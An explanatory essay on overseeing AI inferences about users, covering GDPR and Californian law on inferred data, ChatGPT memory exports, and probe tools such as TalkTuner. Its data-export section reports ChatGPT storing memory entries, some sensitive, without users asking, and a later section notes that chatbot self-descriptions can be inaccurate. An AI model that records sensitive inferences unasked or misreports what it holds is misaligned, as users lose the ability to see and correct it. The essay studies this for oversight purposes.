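# Oversight of AI systems by people who cannot see what was inferred about them

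## What the person cannot see, and why it hinders oversight

Many AI systems draw conclusions about the people they deal with and act on those conclusions. A conclusion about something the person did not state is an inference, such as an income guessed from holiday plans or a mood guessed from a voice. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a user named Alice who asks a chatbot to help her write an email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with the manager or her health. With a suitable prompt, the language model behind the chatbot can infer something about each of these, because it has learned from a great deal of text how workplaces function and how people write to their managers. It may or may not have drawn such inferences while writing the email, and Alice gets a competent draft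 either way.

Three letters keep the parts of the case apart. Let *x* be the data that come from the person, *z* the system's internal reading of her, and *a* the action that the system takes:

*x* → *z* → *a*

Here *x* is Alice's request and any earlier conversations the chatbot can draw on. The reading *z* is whatever the system represents about her job, her manager and her health, and *a* is the draft. Alice does not see *z*. She knows some of *x*, though she may have forgotten what she typed last spring and probably does not think of the time of day she writes as data. She sees some of *a*, but not, for example, an advertisement that the system evaluated but did not show.

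She also cannot easily work out *z* from either *x* or *a*. To infer it from *x*, she would need to know what the model has learned from other people. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 placed a Reddit user in Melbourne because he complained of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with that city. A local driver might not realise that the phrase revealed his location. Inferring *z* from *a* is no easier, because many readings can produce the same action. A system might write a short, apologetic draft because it represented Alice as seriously ill, or as junior and anxious, or because it writes all sick-leave emails that way.

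Anyone who oversees the system, whether Alice or somebody acting for her, therefore has four questions to answer:

1. Does a reading exist?
2. What does it say?
3. Is it right?
4. What does the system, or anyone else, use it for?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A provider (the organisation that runs the system) may confirm that it keeps an interest profile without showing what the profile contains. A system may also correctly infer that a user is pregnant, and that inference may reach an advertiser the user would never have told.

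In a few cases, a provider has built answers to all four questions into the product. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the general topics of conversation and the times of day the account is used. If a new prediction moves an adult's account into the version for teenagers, she receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT, which tell her that a prediction was made. Her settings show the age category, and the page lists its effects, including content limits and the absence of advertisements. Where verification is available, an adult whom the system has misjudged can prove her age to an outside company with a selfie or an identity document. But the page describes no way for her to see which conversations led to the prediction, and she can correct the error only by handing over more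 data. The third question is also unusually easy to answer for age, because a document can prove it, which is not true of an inference that Alice is on bad terms with her manager.

### Memory, inference and the forms a reading takes

Users can see some of what a chatbot holds about them, which can make the rest seem more visible than it is. A memory is an entry about the user that the chatbot stores and reuses in later conversations. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish it from an inference by the number of steps involved. Extracting a fact from what the user wrote takes one step, and drawing a further conclusion from that fact takes another. In their example, a user asking for help with a sick-leave note mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client handoff tonight. She can check these facts against her own recollection. A program then infers from them, with 78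 per cent confidence, that she may feel work pressure while sick, which she never wrote and might dispute.

The line is less clear in a running product, because a stored entry can itself be a conclusion the system has drawn. A list of entries also doesn't cover everything. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary is a high-level view that may omit details, and that the list of sources beneath a personalised answer may not show every factor that shaped it. A user who finds nothing about her health in her summary therefore cannot conclude that *z* contains nothing about it.

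A user model is everything a system represents about a person, and some of it may not be in words. While a language model processes Alice's request, its internal state is a long series of numbers, and any distinction it makes between a nervous employee and a confident one is somewhere in those numbers. A recommender system may represent each viewer as a row of unlabelled numbers. Some inferences are also kept only briefly. For example, a classifier computes the probability that a customer is angry, and the system uses the score to route the call and then discards it.

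### Why the reading stays out of sight

Secrecy is sometimes the reason a person cannot see what was inferred about them, though people often assume it is always the reason. In these cases, the provider holds a profile that its own staff can read and declines to show it to the person. *Tell me something new* (Custers and Vrabec, 2024) notes that companies may treat profiles as corporate secrets on the ground that a competitor could use them to reconstruct the companies' methods. The remedy is legal power to see the profile. The person can make an access request, which is a legal demand for the personal data a provider holds on them, or a court or auditor can inspect the profile in confidence.

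Legal power helps much less when the information is illegible. If a provider gave Alice all the numbers inside its network, she still could not tell what it had inferred about her. Ogbogu argues that rights of access, correction and deletion assume that someone can locate the information, whereas a model spreads what it has learned across its internal representations. His argument concerns what a model retains from training, but the same difficulty arises with its temporary state during a conversation. An overseer needs either a technical tool such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read an attribute from a network's internal activations, or a system designed to write down its inferences in words.

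Once a system has computed a score and discarded it, neither a court order nor a probe can recover it. Someone must have kept a log, or kept the same version of the model and the same input *x* so that an inspector can run the computation again. But a careful provider would prefer not to hold a log of every guess its system has made about users' health.

The last obstacle is that the person may not know there is anything to ask about. An applicant who hears nothing back from an employer does not suspect a personality score, and she cannot make an access request if she does not know whom to send it to. Only measures that do not depend on her asking can help, such as an automatic notice or a regulator's inspection on behalf of everyone affected. Since these obstacles can occur together, an overseer should establish which are present before choosing a remedy. For example, ordering a provider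 to disclose its scores will not help if it keeps none.

### Principals and subjects

It also matters whom the system works for. The principal is the person the system is supposed to act for and who is supposed to be able to correct it. The subject is the person the inference describes. These are often the same person, but when they are not, the subject may have no standing to give the system instructions.

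A chatbot's user is nominally its principal, because she gives the instructions and can reject the result. But other parties also have an interest in what the system infers about her. Monteiro and colleagues point to advertisements based on the context of conversations and to outside tools that act on a user's behalf. They showed eighteen ChatGPT users inferences from their own histories, and the users were much less comfortable with such recipients having this information than with the platform having it.

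The same goes for the user of a feed, except that she gives hardly any instructions. A recommender system takes her clicks, pauses and viewing time as *x*, predicts what will hold her attention, and chooses what to show next. The provider commonly earns money from advertisers. She never sees the items that the system ranked too low to show, so a large part of *a* is hidden from her, as is *z*.

In workplace emotion recognition, the employer is the principal and the worker is only the subject. The employer installs software that takes a worker's face or voice as *x* and produces a legible label, such as "frustrated", which a supervisor reads on a screen. The worker has the best evidence of how she felt, but she is the only person in the arrangement who may never see the label.

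In a brain–computer interface, electrodes record neural activity and a model called the decoder turns it into text, movement or a label. Someone who moves a cursor or speaks through an implant is the principal in a strong sense, because the device is meant to carry out her intentions. She cannot inspect even the recorded signals, *x*, because people do not perceive their own neural activity as data. She notices when the cursor goes the wrong way, but she would not notice if the decoder also estimated her attention or mood without changing anything on the screen.

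### Weaker legal protection for inferences

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to answering the four questions. It has applied since 2018 and gives people rights over their personal data. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that these rights are considerably weaker for inferences, which they call "economy class" personal data. In the notation above, people have a good deal of control over *x* but very little over *z*.

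Wachter and Mittelstadt start from judgments of the European Court of Justice. In *Nowak* (2017), brought by an examination candidate, the Court accepted that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but held that he had to challenge the marking if he objected to them. They read this and earlier judgments as consistently holding that data protection law governs what goes into an evaluation, and that a person who disputes the evaluation itself must rely on whatever other law applies, if any does.

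The Regulation's articles fall short on each of these questions. They require an organisation to notify a person when it collects data from her or obtains them from a third party. An inference that the organisation draws itself fits neither description, so a company can avoid the duty by doing its own inferring. The right of access is wider, but it is limited by trade secrets and the rights of others, and the Court has in one case accepted a summary in place of a copy. The right to rectification depends on having a fact to check the data against. A person who could refute a wrong income bracket can hardly refute a judgement such as "high-risk borrower", or a prediction that she will apply for a mortgage within two years. She can always stop the use of her data for direct marketing by objecting, but an objection to other uses has to outweigh the organisation's "compelling legitimate grounds",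 which the Regulation does not define. The right to contest a decision applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and Wachter and Mittelstadt doubt that it achieves much unless some other rule sets out how such decisions should be made.

Custers and Vrabec later went through the same rights one by one, working mainly from the wording of the articles, and came to more mixed conclusions.

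| Right under the GDPR | Collected data | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Ambiguous | Partly |
| Access | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Rectification | Yes | No | No |
| Erasure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restriction of processing | Yes | Yes, by one route | Yes, by one route |
| Portability | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Objection, and automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

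On this reading, "economy class" describes the rights to find out and to correct better than the rights to erase and object. But a person has to find out about an inference before she can object to it, so a weak right to find out also limits the right to object. According to Custers and Vrabec, a narrow interpretation tells people only what they already knew about themselves, while a broad one soon conflicts with trade secrets and other people's privacy.

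Sensitive inferences are the main exception. The Regulation gives special protection to data revealing matters such as health, political opinions or sexual orientation, and an organisation cannot justify processing them by its own legitimate interests alone. When Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, commentators disagreed about whether ordinary data counts as sensitive when someone could infer a sensitive fact from it. One held that a pizzeria's records of deliveries to a drug treatment centre become sensitive only if the pizzeria means to infer something about its customers' health. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that the Court took a much broader view in 2022, holding that the special protection covers publishing the name of a person's partner, because a reader can deduce sexual orientation from it. Alice therefore has a stronger claim over what a system infers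 about her health than over what it infers about her standing with her manager.

The GDPR amendments proposed in the Digital Omnibus package have so far left this protection in place. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that the European Commission had removed a change to the treatment of sensitive data from its final proposal. EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) that a compromise text under discussion among the member states also appeared to drop the changes to the definition of personal data and to the article on automated decisions.

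Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences: those that invade privacy or damage reputation, and those that nobody can readily verify but that feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference as unreasonable. They concede that this right would have to be reconciled with trade secrets and the freedom to conduct a business. It could help oversight because the organisation, which can see *z*, would have to act first, even if the person suspected nothing. But a method that is reliable across thousands of people can still be wrong about Alice, and she could challenge the inference only if she knew it had been made.

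## Asking the provider for the inferences it holds

The most direct way for Alice to find out what a provider has inferred about her is to ask the provider. She can check her account settings, download her data, make an access request, or ask the chatbot. Each route returns a different part of the user model, so an overseer who relies on one needs to know what it leaves out.

### Settings pages

A settings page shows inferences that the provider has kept, can put into words and has decided to display. ChatGPT's pages for memory and predicted age category are examples, as are the pages where Google and Facebook list the interests they attribute to a user for advertising. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research on such advertising pages, which found that users were often surprised by what the companies had inferred and used the pages to change some entries.

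If a settings page lists an inference about Alice, that is good evidence that the inference exists, and she can read it. A missing entry is only weak evidence that no inference was made, because the page shows neither discarded scores nor unlabelled numbers. European data protection authorities do not insist on such a page. In guidelines that Custers and Vrabec quote, they suggest only that organisations "may want to consider" letting people check their profiles. People without an account have no settings page to check. Custers and Vrabec mention Acxiom, a data broker that claims to have files on 2.5 billion people, most of whom are unaware of it.

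### Data exports

Many services let a user download her data. ChatGPT's export contains her conversations, including the time of each message and the model that answered it, as well as the conversations she shared and the answers she rated. Most of this is *x* and *a*, which she has already seen. But in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recovered memory entries, which are part of *z*, from the export.

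The exports came from 80 regular ChatGPT users who had signed up through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They obtained their data under the GDPR's right of access and gave the files to researchers, a practice called data donation. Nearly all lived in Europe or the United States, almost three quarters were men, and two thirds were under 35.

ChatGPT uses a tool called "bio" to store, update and delete memory entries. Each use leaves the phrase "model set context updated" in the conversation record. Dash and colleagues searched for that phrase. Every message in the export points to the one before it, so they could trace back to the text ChatGPT had sent to the tool, which is the memory entry, and then to the user message that prompted it. They found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of the 80 users. The conversations contained 22,971 user messages, so about one in eleven led to an entry.

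They then examined who had started each entry, what it contained and how closely it matched what the user had written. They used simple text searches for some of this and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for the rest.

| Finding | How they measured it | Model's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT started 96% of entries | No word such as "remember" or "save" in the user's message | Not applicable |
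| 28% contain personal data, and 7% contain sensitive data | GPT-4o applied the GDPR's definitions | 74% |
| 52% contain psychological content | GPT-4o applied seven categories of mental state | 93% |
| 84% overlap with the user's context | Share of an entry's words that also occur in that context | Not applicable |
| 77% state or paraphrase what the user said | GPT-4o gave a score from 1 to 5 | 94% |

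The 96 per cent figure depends on a search for trigger words. If Alice wrote "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", the search could miss her request, and if she asked how to save money, it could wrongly count that as a request to save a memory. All the trigger words that Dash and colleagues name are English, but 30 of the 65 users mostly wrote in other languages. The true figure may therefore be somewhat different, but it is unlikely that users started most entries. According to OpenAI's own documentation, ChatGPT may save details without the user asking.

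The estimate that 28 per cent of entries contain personal data is rougher. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74 per cent of the time. The figure is also probably far too low under the legal definition. Custers and Vrabec explain that information usually becomes personal data once someone ascribes it to an identifiable individual, and a memory entry normally ascribes something to the account holder. The sensitive entries matter more, because OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT's training discourages it from remembering such information unless the user asks. By GPT-4o's labels, 54 per cent of participants had at least one sensitive entry, and 35 per cent had an entry about their health.

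GPT-4o's labels for psychological content matched the human ones much better, but the category is broad. Dash and colleagues took it from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. One entry recorded that the user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family, but emotions appeared in only 14 per cent of the psychological entries. Desires appeared in 73 per cent. These include ordinary preferences and goals, so a wish to learn Spanish would presumably count.

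The 84 per cent is an average share of matching words, not the share of entries that are faithful to the user, and it varies with how much text the researchers compared. The overlap was 47 per cent for the triggering message alone and 63 per cent for all the user's messages in the conversation. It reached 84 per cent only when the researchers added memory entries, including those from earlier conversations, and ChatGPT had written those entries itself.

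GPT-4o's scores are more informative, although they use the same wide context. It rated 77 per cent of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. So about 470 of the 2,050 entries may go beyond what the user said, and are closer to inferences than to memories. Some entries scored low because GPT-4o did not see the files that users had uploaded, but others did go beyond the user's words. For example, after a user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." An entry can also match the user's words exactly and still be false, as when Alice asks about a friend's illness as though it were her own.

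The method finds only what ChatGPT saved as a separate entry. In April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations as well, so someone who repeats the search on a new export may miss material that shapes the answers she gets.

Dash and colleagues also estimated what ChatGPT would hold if it saved something from every message. They adapted smaller models to imitate its memory entries and ran them on messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28 per cent to between 32 and 35 per cent. They then built Attribution Shield, a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated nearly all the new versions as less revealing, and the researchers thought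 that about nine in ten still led to useful answers. The tool can limit future inferences, but it does not show Alice what the provider has already inferred.

### What another model can infer from an export

An export can also serve as raw material for new inferences. The Reflective Layer, which Monteiro and colleagues built to study how people react to inferences about themselves, processes a ChatGPT export in four steps:

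1. A language model extracts factual records from the user's messages and links each record to its source.
2. It combines these records with related earlier ones and proposes inferences that go beyond them. Each has a confidence score and belongs to one of six categories: identity, psychometric traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals.
3. It scores how sensitive each inference is, after considering the type of information, the social setting, what people expect in that setting and the harm that disclosure could do.
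4. It revises the inferences, merges duplicates and displays the rest as a graph, a dashboard and a ranked list, so that the user can trace each one back to her own words.

The eighteen participants in the study, all in the United States, used the tool to explore their own histories. In each category, they rated one inference they picked and the most sensitive one they had not picked. One participant had only a single inference about relationships, so there were 215 ratings instead of 216.

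On a five-point scale, participants averaged 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset", and their average comfort with an inference was about 4. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some of these inferences misrepresented the person. For example, one participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about the applicant. Other inferences were correct but did not fit what the participant expected the system to do with the conversation. Participants considered 166 inferences accurate but did not think 23 of them were worth the system knowing. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

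Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 surprising ones and 3.17 for the 12 expected ones, though both samples are small. The setting may partly explain the calm overall reaction. The participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, the inferences stayed inside the study's application, and no one acted on them.

The Reflective Layer shows what a model *could* infer from someone's conversations, which may not be what ChatGPT *did* infer. It is a separate program, and ChatGPT may never have drawn any of the 215 inferences. ChatGPT may also have drawn others, because a provider can use signals that the tool ignores, such as the times of day that OpenAI uses to predict age. Monteiro and colleagues say they cannot tell from their study whether a commercial system would form, keep or use the same inferences. This distinction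 is hard to keep in mind when reading about oneself. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said "Oh, my God, it knows." An overseer can use such a tool to decide which inferences to ask a provider about, but its output does not prove that the provider holds them.

### Access requests in Europe and California

Unlike the other routes, an access request legally obliges the provider to answer. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Alice can ask whether the provider processes data about her, which may help her find out whether it holds an inference. She can obtain a copy of the data, which may show what was inferred, though she cannot learn from the reply whether an inference is right. She can also ask what the provider uses the data for and who receives them, and Custers and Vrabec report that the European Court of Justice has extended this to the names of specific recipients.

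People do not need an account to use this right. Custers and Vrabec give the example of people who have never joined Facebook but whose data it collects through the "like" buttons on other websites. These people can also demand confirmation.

It is less certain how much of the inferred data she can obtain. The best argument for including inferences is that recital 63, in the Regulation's preamble, lists diagnoses and doctors' assessments among the things a patient may see. Doctors produce these, so the right must reach beyond what the patient supplied. The right also covers mistakes, since a false statement about someone in a database is still that person's personal data. But it doesn't cover a statistical pattern such as "55 per cent of teenagers are gamers". The pattern yields personal data only when someone applies it to an individual, as in "John, a teenager, has a 55 per cent probability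 of being a gamer".

In *YS* (2014) the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, but in *Nowak* it accepted that an examiner's comments were. Custers and Vrabec suggest that one could combine the two judgments into a rule that lets Alice see the input data and the resulting inference, but not the model that connects them. They doubt that either judgment settles the question, because neither involved an algorithm.

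Organisations can also rely on the exceptions for trade secrets and the rights of others, and a court may find it disproportionate to make them search many internal systems. When Custers and Vrabec wrote, there was hardly any case law on trade secrets, so organisations largely decided for themselves how to weigh those secrets against a person's right of access. The Court narrowed that discretion in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case mainly about explaining automated decisions. A company that invokes trade secrets must now give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

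Even when read broadly, Article 15 covers only what the organisation holds, so Alice cannot use it to obtain deleted scores. She will also learn very little from a copy of unlabelled numbers.

California's privacy law deals with inferred data more explicitly than the GDPR does, as do those of Colorado and Washington, Custers and Vrabec note. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers may therefore ask for inferences that a business generated internally, and that the business must disclose them unless it can show that an exception applies. Californians therefore do not need to argue from a recital about medical records. But the inference must contribute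 to a profile, which arguably excludes a guess that a chatbot makes while writing one email and never stores.

### The European proposal to narrow access requests

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could make it easier for organisations to refuse access requests. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the proposal could restrict requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. This would greatly affect requests for inferences, because people often make them for other purposes, such as challenging a dismissal or a refused loan.

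Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld drivers' claims against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, and ordered both to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. According to the study, under the amendments an employer or platform could object that a worker was really collecting evidence for a dispute.

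This is a prediction by researchers working for a trade union body, and courts might read the new clause narrowly. Even then, a test of purpose would require the worker to defend her reasons for requesting the data before she had seen it, while the company held the evidence that might justify them.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. A narrower definition would reduce what people can request under Article 15, which covers only personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes Council support for simplifying how organisations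 respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests. The GDPR already allows organisations to refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The main question for the final text is whether a request can count as unfounded, or as an abuse, because of what the person intends to do with the data.

Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from two parliamentary committees in June that largely preserved safeguards for people's rights over their data. But Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in early October that the opposing sides in Parliament were still far from agreement, and Parliament was still discussing the proposal when Turki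 wrote on 17 November. This leaves very little time to meet the deadline national leaders set in March, when they called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The existing right of access continues to apply in the meantime.

### Asking the chatbot itself

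Alice can also type "What do you know about me?" into the chat. This is the easiest route and may produce the most readable answer, but the answer is poor evidence of what the user model contains.

A language model generates its reply from the text it has been given: Alice's question, the conversation so far, and any memory entries or past conversations that the product has added. Suppose it states with equal confidence that she has a junior job, gets frequent fevers and is nervous about her manager. The statement about fevers may come from a stored memory entry. The one about her manager may be an inference the model drew only because she asked, or it may have no basis.

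A reply that sounds right does not help much either. Dash and colleagues adapted other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory entries, using only ten examples from five users for one version. The models were given a user's messages but not the entry ChatGPT had stored, yet two of the researchers rated between 78 and 84 per cent of the imitations as highly similar to the real entries. If an outside model can do this from the conversation alone, a convincing description of Alice does not show that ChatGPT had stored it before she asked.

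The reply can also omit scores from other parts of the product, such as an age classifier or an advertising system, because the model that writes it may not have access to them. The model may also describe its own workings incorrectly, because it generates that description in the same way as any other text. A reply of "I have no information about your health" may therefore mean only that the text given to the model contained none.

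Alice can find out more by testing each statement separately:

- She can look for it on the memory page and in her export. A match shows that the provider stored it.
- She can ask again several times with memory switched off. If the statement appears only when memory is on, it probably depends on stored material.
- She can give her old conversations to another company's model and ask the same question. If that model makes the same statement, the conversations are enough to produce it, and ChatGPT need not have held it beforehand.
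- She can mention a harmless invented fact, such as a fictitious pet, and ask about it in a new conversation. If the pet turns up, information is passing between conversations, whether or not the memory page lists it.

These checks can distinguish stored material from fresh guesses reasonably well, and a suspicious result gives her something specific to put in an access request. They do not show whether the model represented her as nervous while writing the sick-leave email, because any such representation existed only in the network's activations.

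## Reading a model's inferences from its internal state

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. Someone with a copy of the model can record them while it writes Alice's email and try to work out what they represent. Most of this research uses open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download.

### How a probe is trained

The usual tool is a probe. Suppose a researcher wants one that reads a user's education. She collects several thousand conversations, each labelled with the user's level of education, and runs them through the model. For each conversation she records the activations at one layer and one position, often the last word. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. She then fits a simple classifier to these lists. With two possible labels, school and university,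 the classifier is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the language model, until *p*, the probability of a university education, is high for the graduates and low for everyone else. The researcher then measures how often the probe gives the right label for conversations not used in training.

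She can also use the weights to intervene, a technique known as steering. If she adds a multiple of *w* to *h* while the model is writing, the activations become more like those for a graduate, and she can see whether the answer changes.

High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the label, but not that the model inferred anything. The activations are computed from the conversation, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the conversation does. If a user mentions her thesis supervisor, the probe could recover the label even if the network only carried those words forward. The model may also not use the information when it writes its answer.

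The choice of labels also matters. A probe trained on users' true education learns to predict that, rather than the education the model infers. If the model treats a self-taught engineer as a graduate, an accurate probe might still return "school", and an overseer looking for such errors would miss it.

### The TalkTuner dashboard

*Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) traces the best-known attempt to show users such readings to a 2023 chat. Fernanda Viegas, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. Viegas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model had an internal representation of gender. In 2024, with Yida Chen and others, they published TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard beside the conversation.

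The dashboard runs on Llama-2-Chat, an older open-weight model. It displays the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as read by probes, with a confidence for each, and updates these readings during the conversation. The user can also change an attribute to see whether she gets a different answer as, for example, an older or poorer person.

To get labelled conversations for training the probes, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. They trained two sets of probes. The reading probes take the activations after an added prompt about the user, and their accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98. The control probes, which they used for steering, take the activations at the end of the user's message, and their accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.96.

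Nineteen students tried the dashboard. According to Weaver, seven said explicitly that it made the chatbot more transparent. Some felt validated and others felt surveilled. One said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see it and be able to adjust it. The study is good evidence that people find such a display interesting and sometimes uncomfortable, but much weaker evidence that the display is accurate, because participants had no independent record of the chatbot's inferences to compare with the screen.

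*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven interfaces to the internal state of AI models and classes only three, including TalkTuner, as suitable for ordinary users. The other two display the chatbot's personality traits, so TalkTuner is the only one of the eleven that shows what a model represents about its user.

### How much the wording alone gives away

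In slides for a talk about the dashboard, Viegas (2024) asked whether its probes capture attributes of the user or only of the user's words. For example, when a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts that the user is wealthy.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to find out, which is to compare a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple method can reach from the surface of the text. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full text. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe is informative to the extent that it gets above the floor:

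share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the dashboard, Garg computed the floor with a classifier that contains no language model. It counts words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns which go with each label. He trained it on the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues used. The table shows accuracies. The "new style" column is for a classifier trained on the users played by GPT-3.5 and tested on those played by Llama-2-Chat.

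| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording of whole conversation | Wording of user's turns | Wording, new style | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | No data | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The word counter did about as well as the probes. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 from the user's turns alone, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 for the control probes. With the whole conversation, every control probe scored below the floor, and every reading probe was within the floor's margin of error.

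Gender shows how the formula works. Garg sets the ceiling at 1 and the floor is 0.92, so the headroom is 0.08. The reading probe's accuracy of 0.94 recovers about a quarter of that, and the control probe's 0.91 gives a negative share because it is below the floor. With so little headroom, a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy changes the share drastically, so Garg relies on comparing the accuracies directly instead.

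The scores are so high because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote these conversations to display the attribute, so a role-played pensioner, for example, mentions her pension. The fall to between 0.76 and 0.90 in the new style suggests that the word counter had also learned something about how GPT-3.5 writes that is unrelated to age or gender.

Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model. Garg points out that the published accuracies cannot show whether it does, because a probe could reach an accuracy of 0.98 both on a model that represented the user's age and on one that only passed on the word "pension".

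### What data would settle it

Garg addresses this by using conversations whose wording does not cue the attribute. The conversations must still contain some clue, or the model would have nothing to infer, but using that clue must require knowledge that a word counter could not learn from the training examples. The "hook turn" that gave away a Reddit user's city is a clue of this kind. If no training conversation mentions hook turns, a word counter cannot learn to link the phrase to Melbourne, but a language model may already do so.

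One way to do this is to train the probe on one kind of clue and test it on another. For example, the training conversations could reveal age through mentions of school and pensions, and the test conversations through the music people grew up with. Garg reanalysed another study, in which researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using only comparisons between numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.97 on the translations, while the word counter scored 0.49, which is no better than chance.

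The conversations should also come from real people who have stated their own age or education. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on the dashboard asked for this, and that some were concerned that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. A probe that passed such a test would show that the model represents the attribute. Researchers would still need to change that representation and check whether the answers change, to show that it affects them.

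### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, address the problem of labels differently. They train on the model's own answers about the user, because an overseer wants to know how the model represents her, whether or not it is right. By a "belief" they mean the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers to a question about her. Their method has five steps:

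1. They choose 13 attributes, each with a short list of values. Five are social and demographic, such as gender and income. Eight concern the interaction, such as emotional state and trust in AI.
2. They give the model a conversation *c* followed by a multiple-choice question about one attribute *a*, and record the probability of each option. They repeat this with at least four versions of the question, changing the order of the options, and average the results. This gives the target probabilities, *b*.
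3. They run the same model on the conversation without the question and take the 4,096 activations at the last position, *h*. A matrix **A** compresses these to 128 numbers: *v* = **A***h*.
4. They give a second copy of the model the question without the conversation. A matrix **B** expands *v* to 4,096 numbers again, and they add these to the second copy's activations. The second copy then produces its own probabilities, *b̂*.
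5. They adjust **A** and **B**, but not the model, to bring *b̂* as close as possible to *b*.

The loss function that they minimise is the average gap between the two sets of probabilities over all conversations and attributes:

*L* = E<sub>c,a</sub> [ D<sub>KL</sub>( *b* ‖ *b̂* ) ], where D<sub>KL</sub>( *b* ‖ *b̂* ) = Σ *b*(*value*) · log( *b*(*value*) / *b̂*(*value*) )

D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If the model gives "university" 80 per cent and "school" 20 per cent after the conversation, and the second copy gives each 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.19. Since the second copy never receives the conversation, any information it has about this user must come through the 128 numbers.

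Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices for three open-weight models of seven to eight billion parameters. They used about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 prompts written to get around a model's safety training, so more than half of the training data is unlike anything Alice would type.

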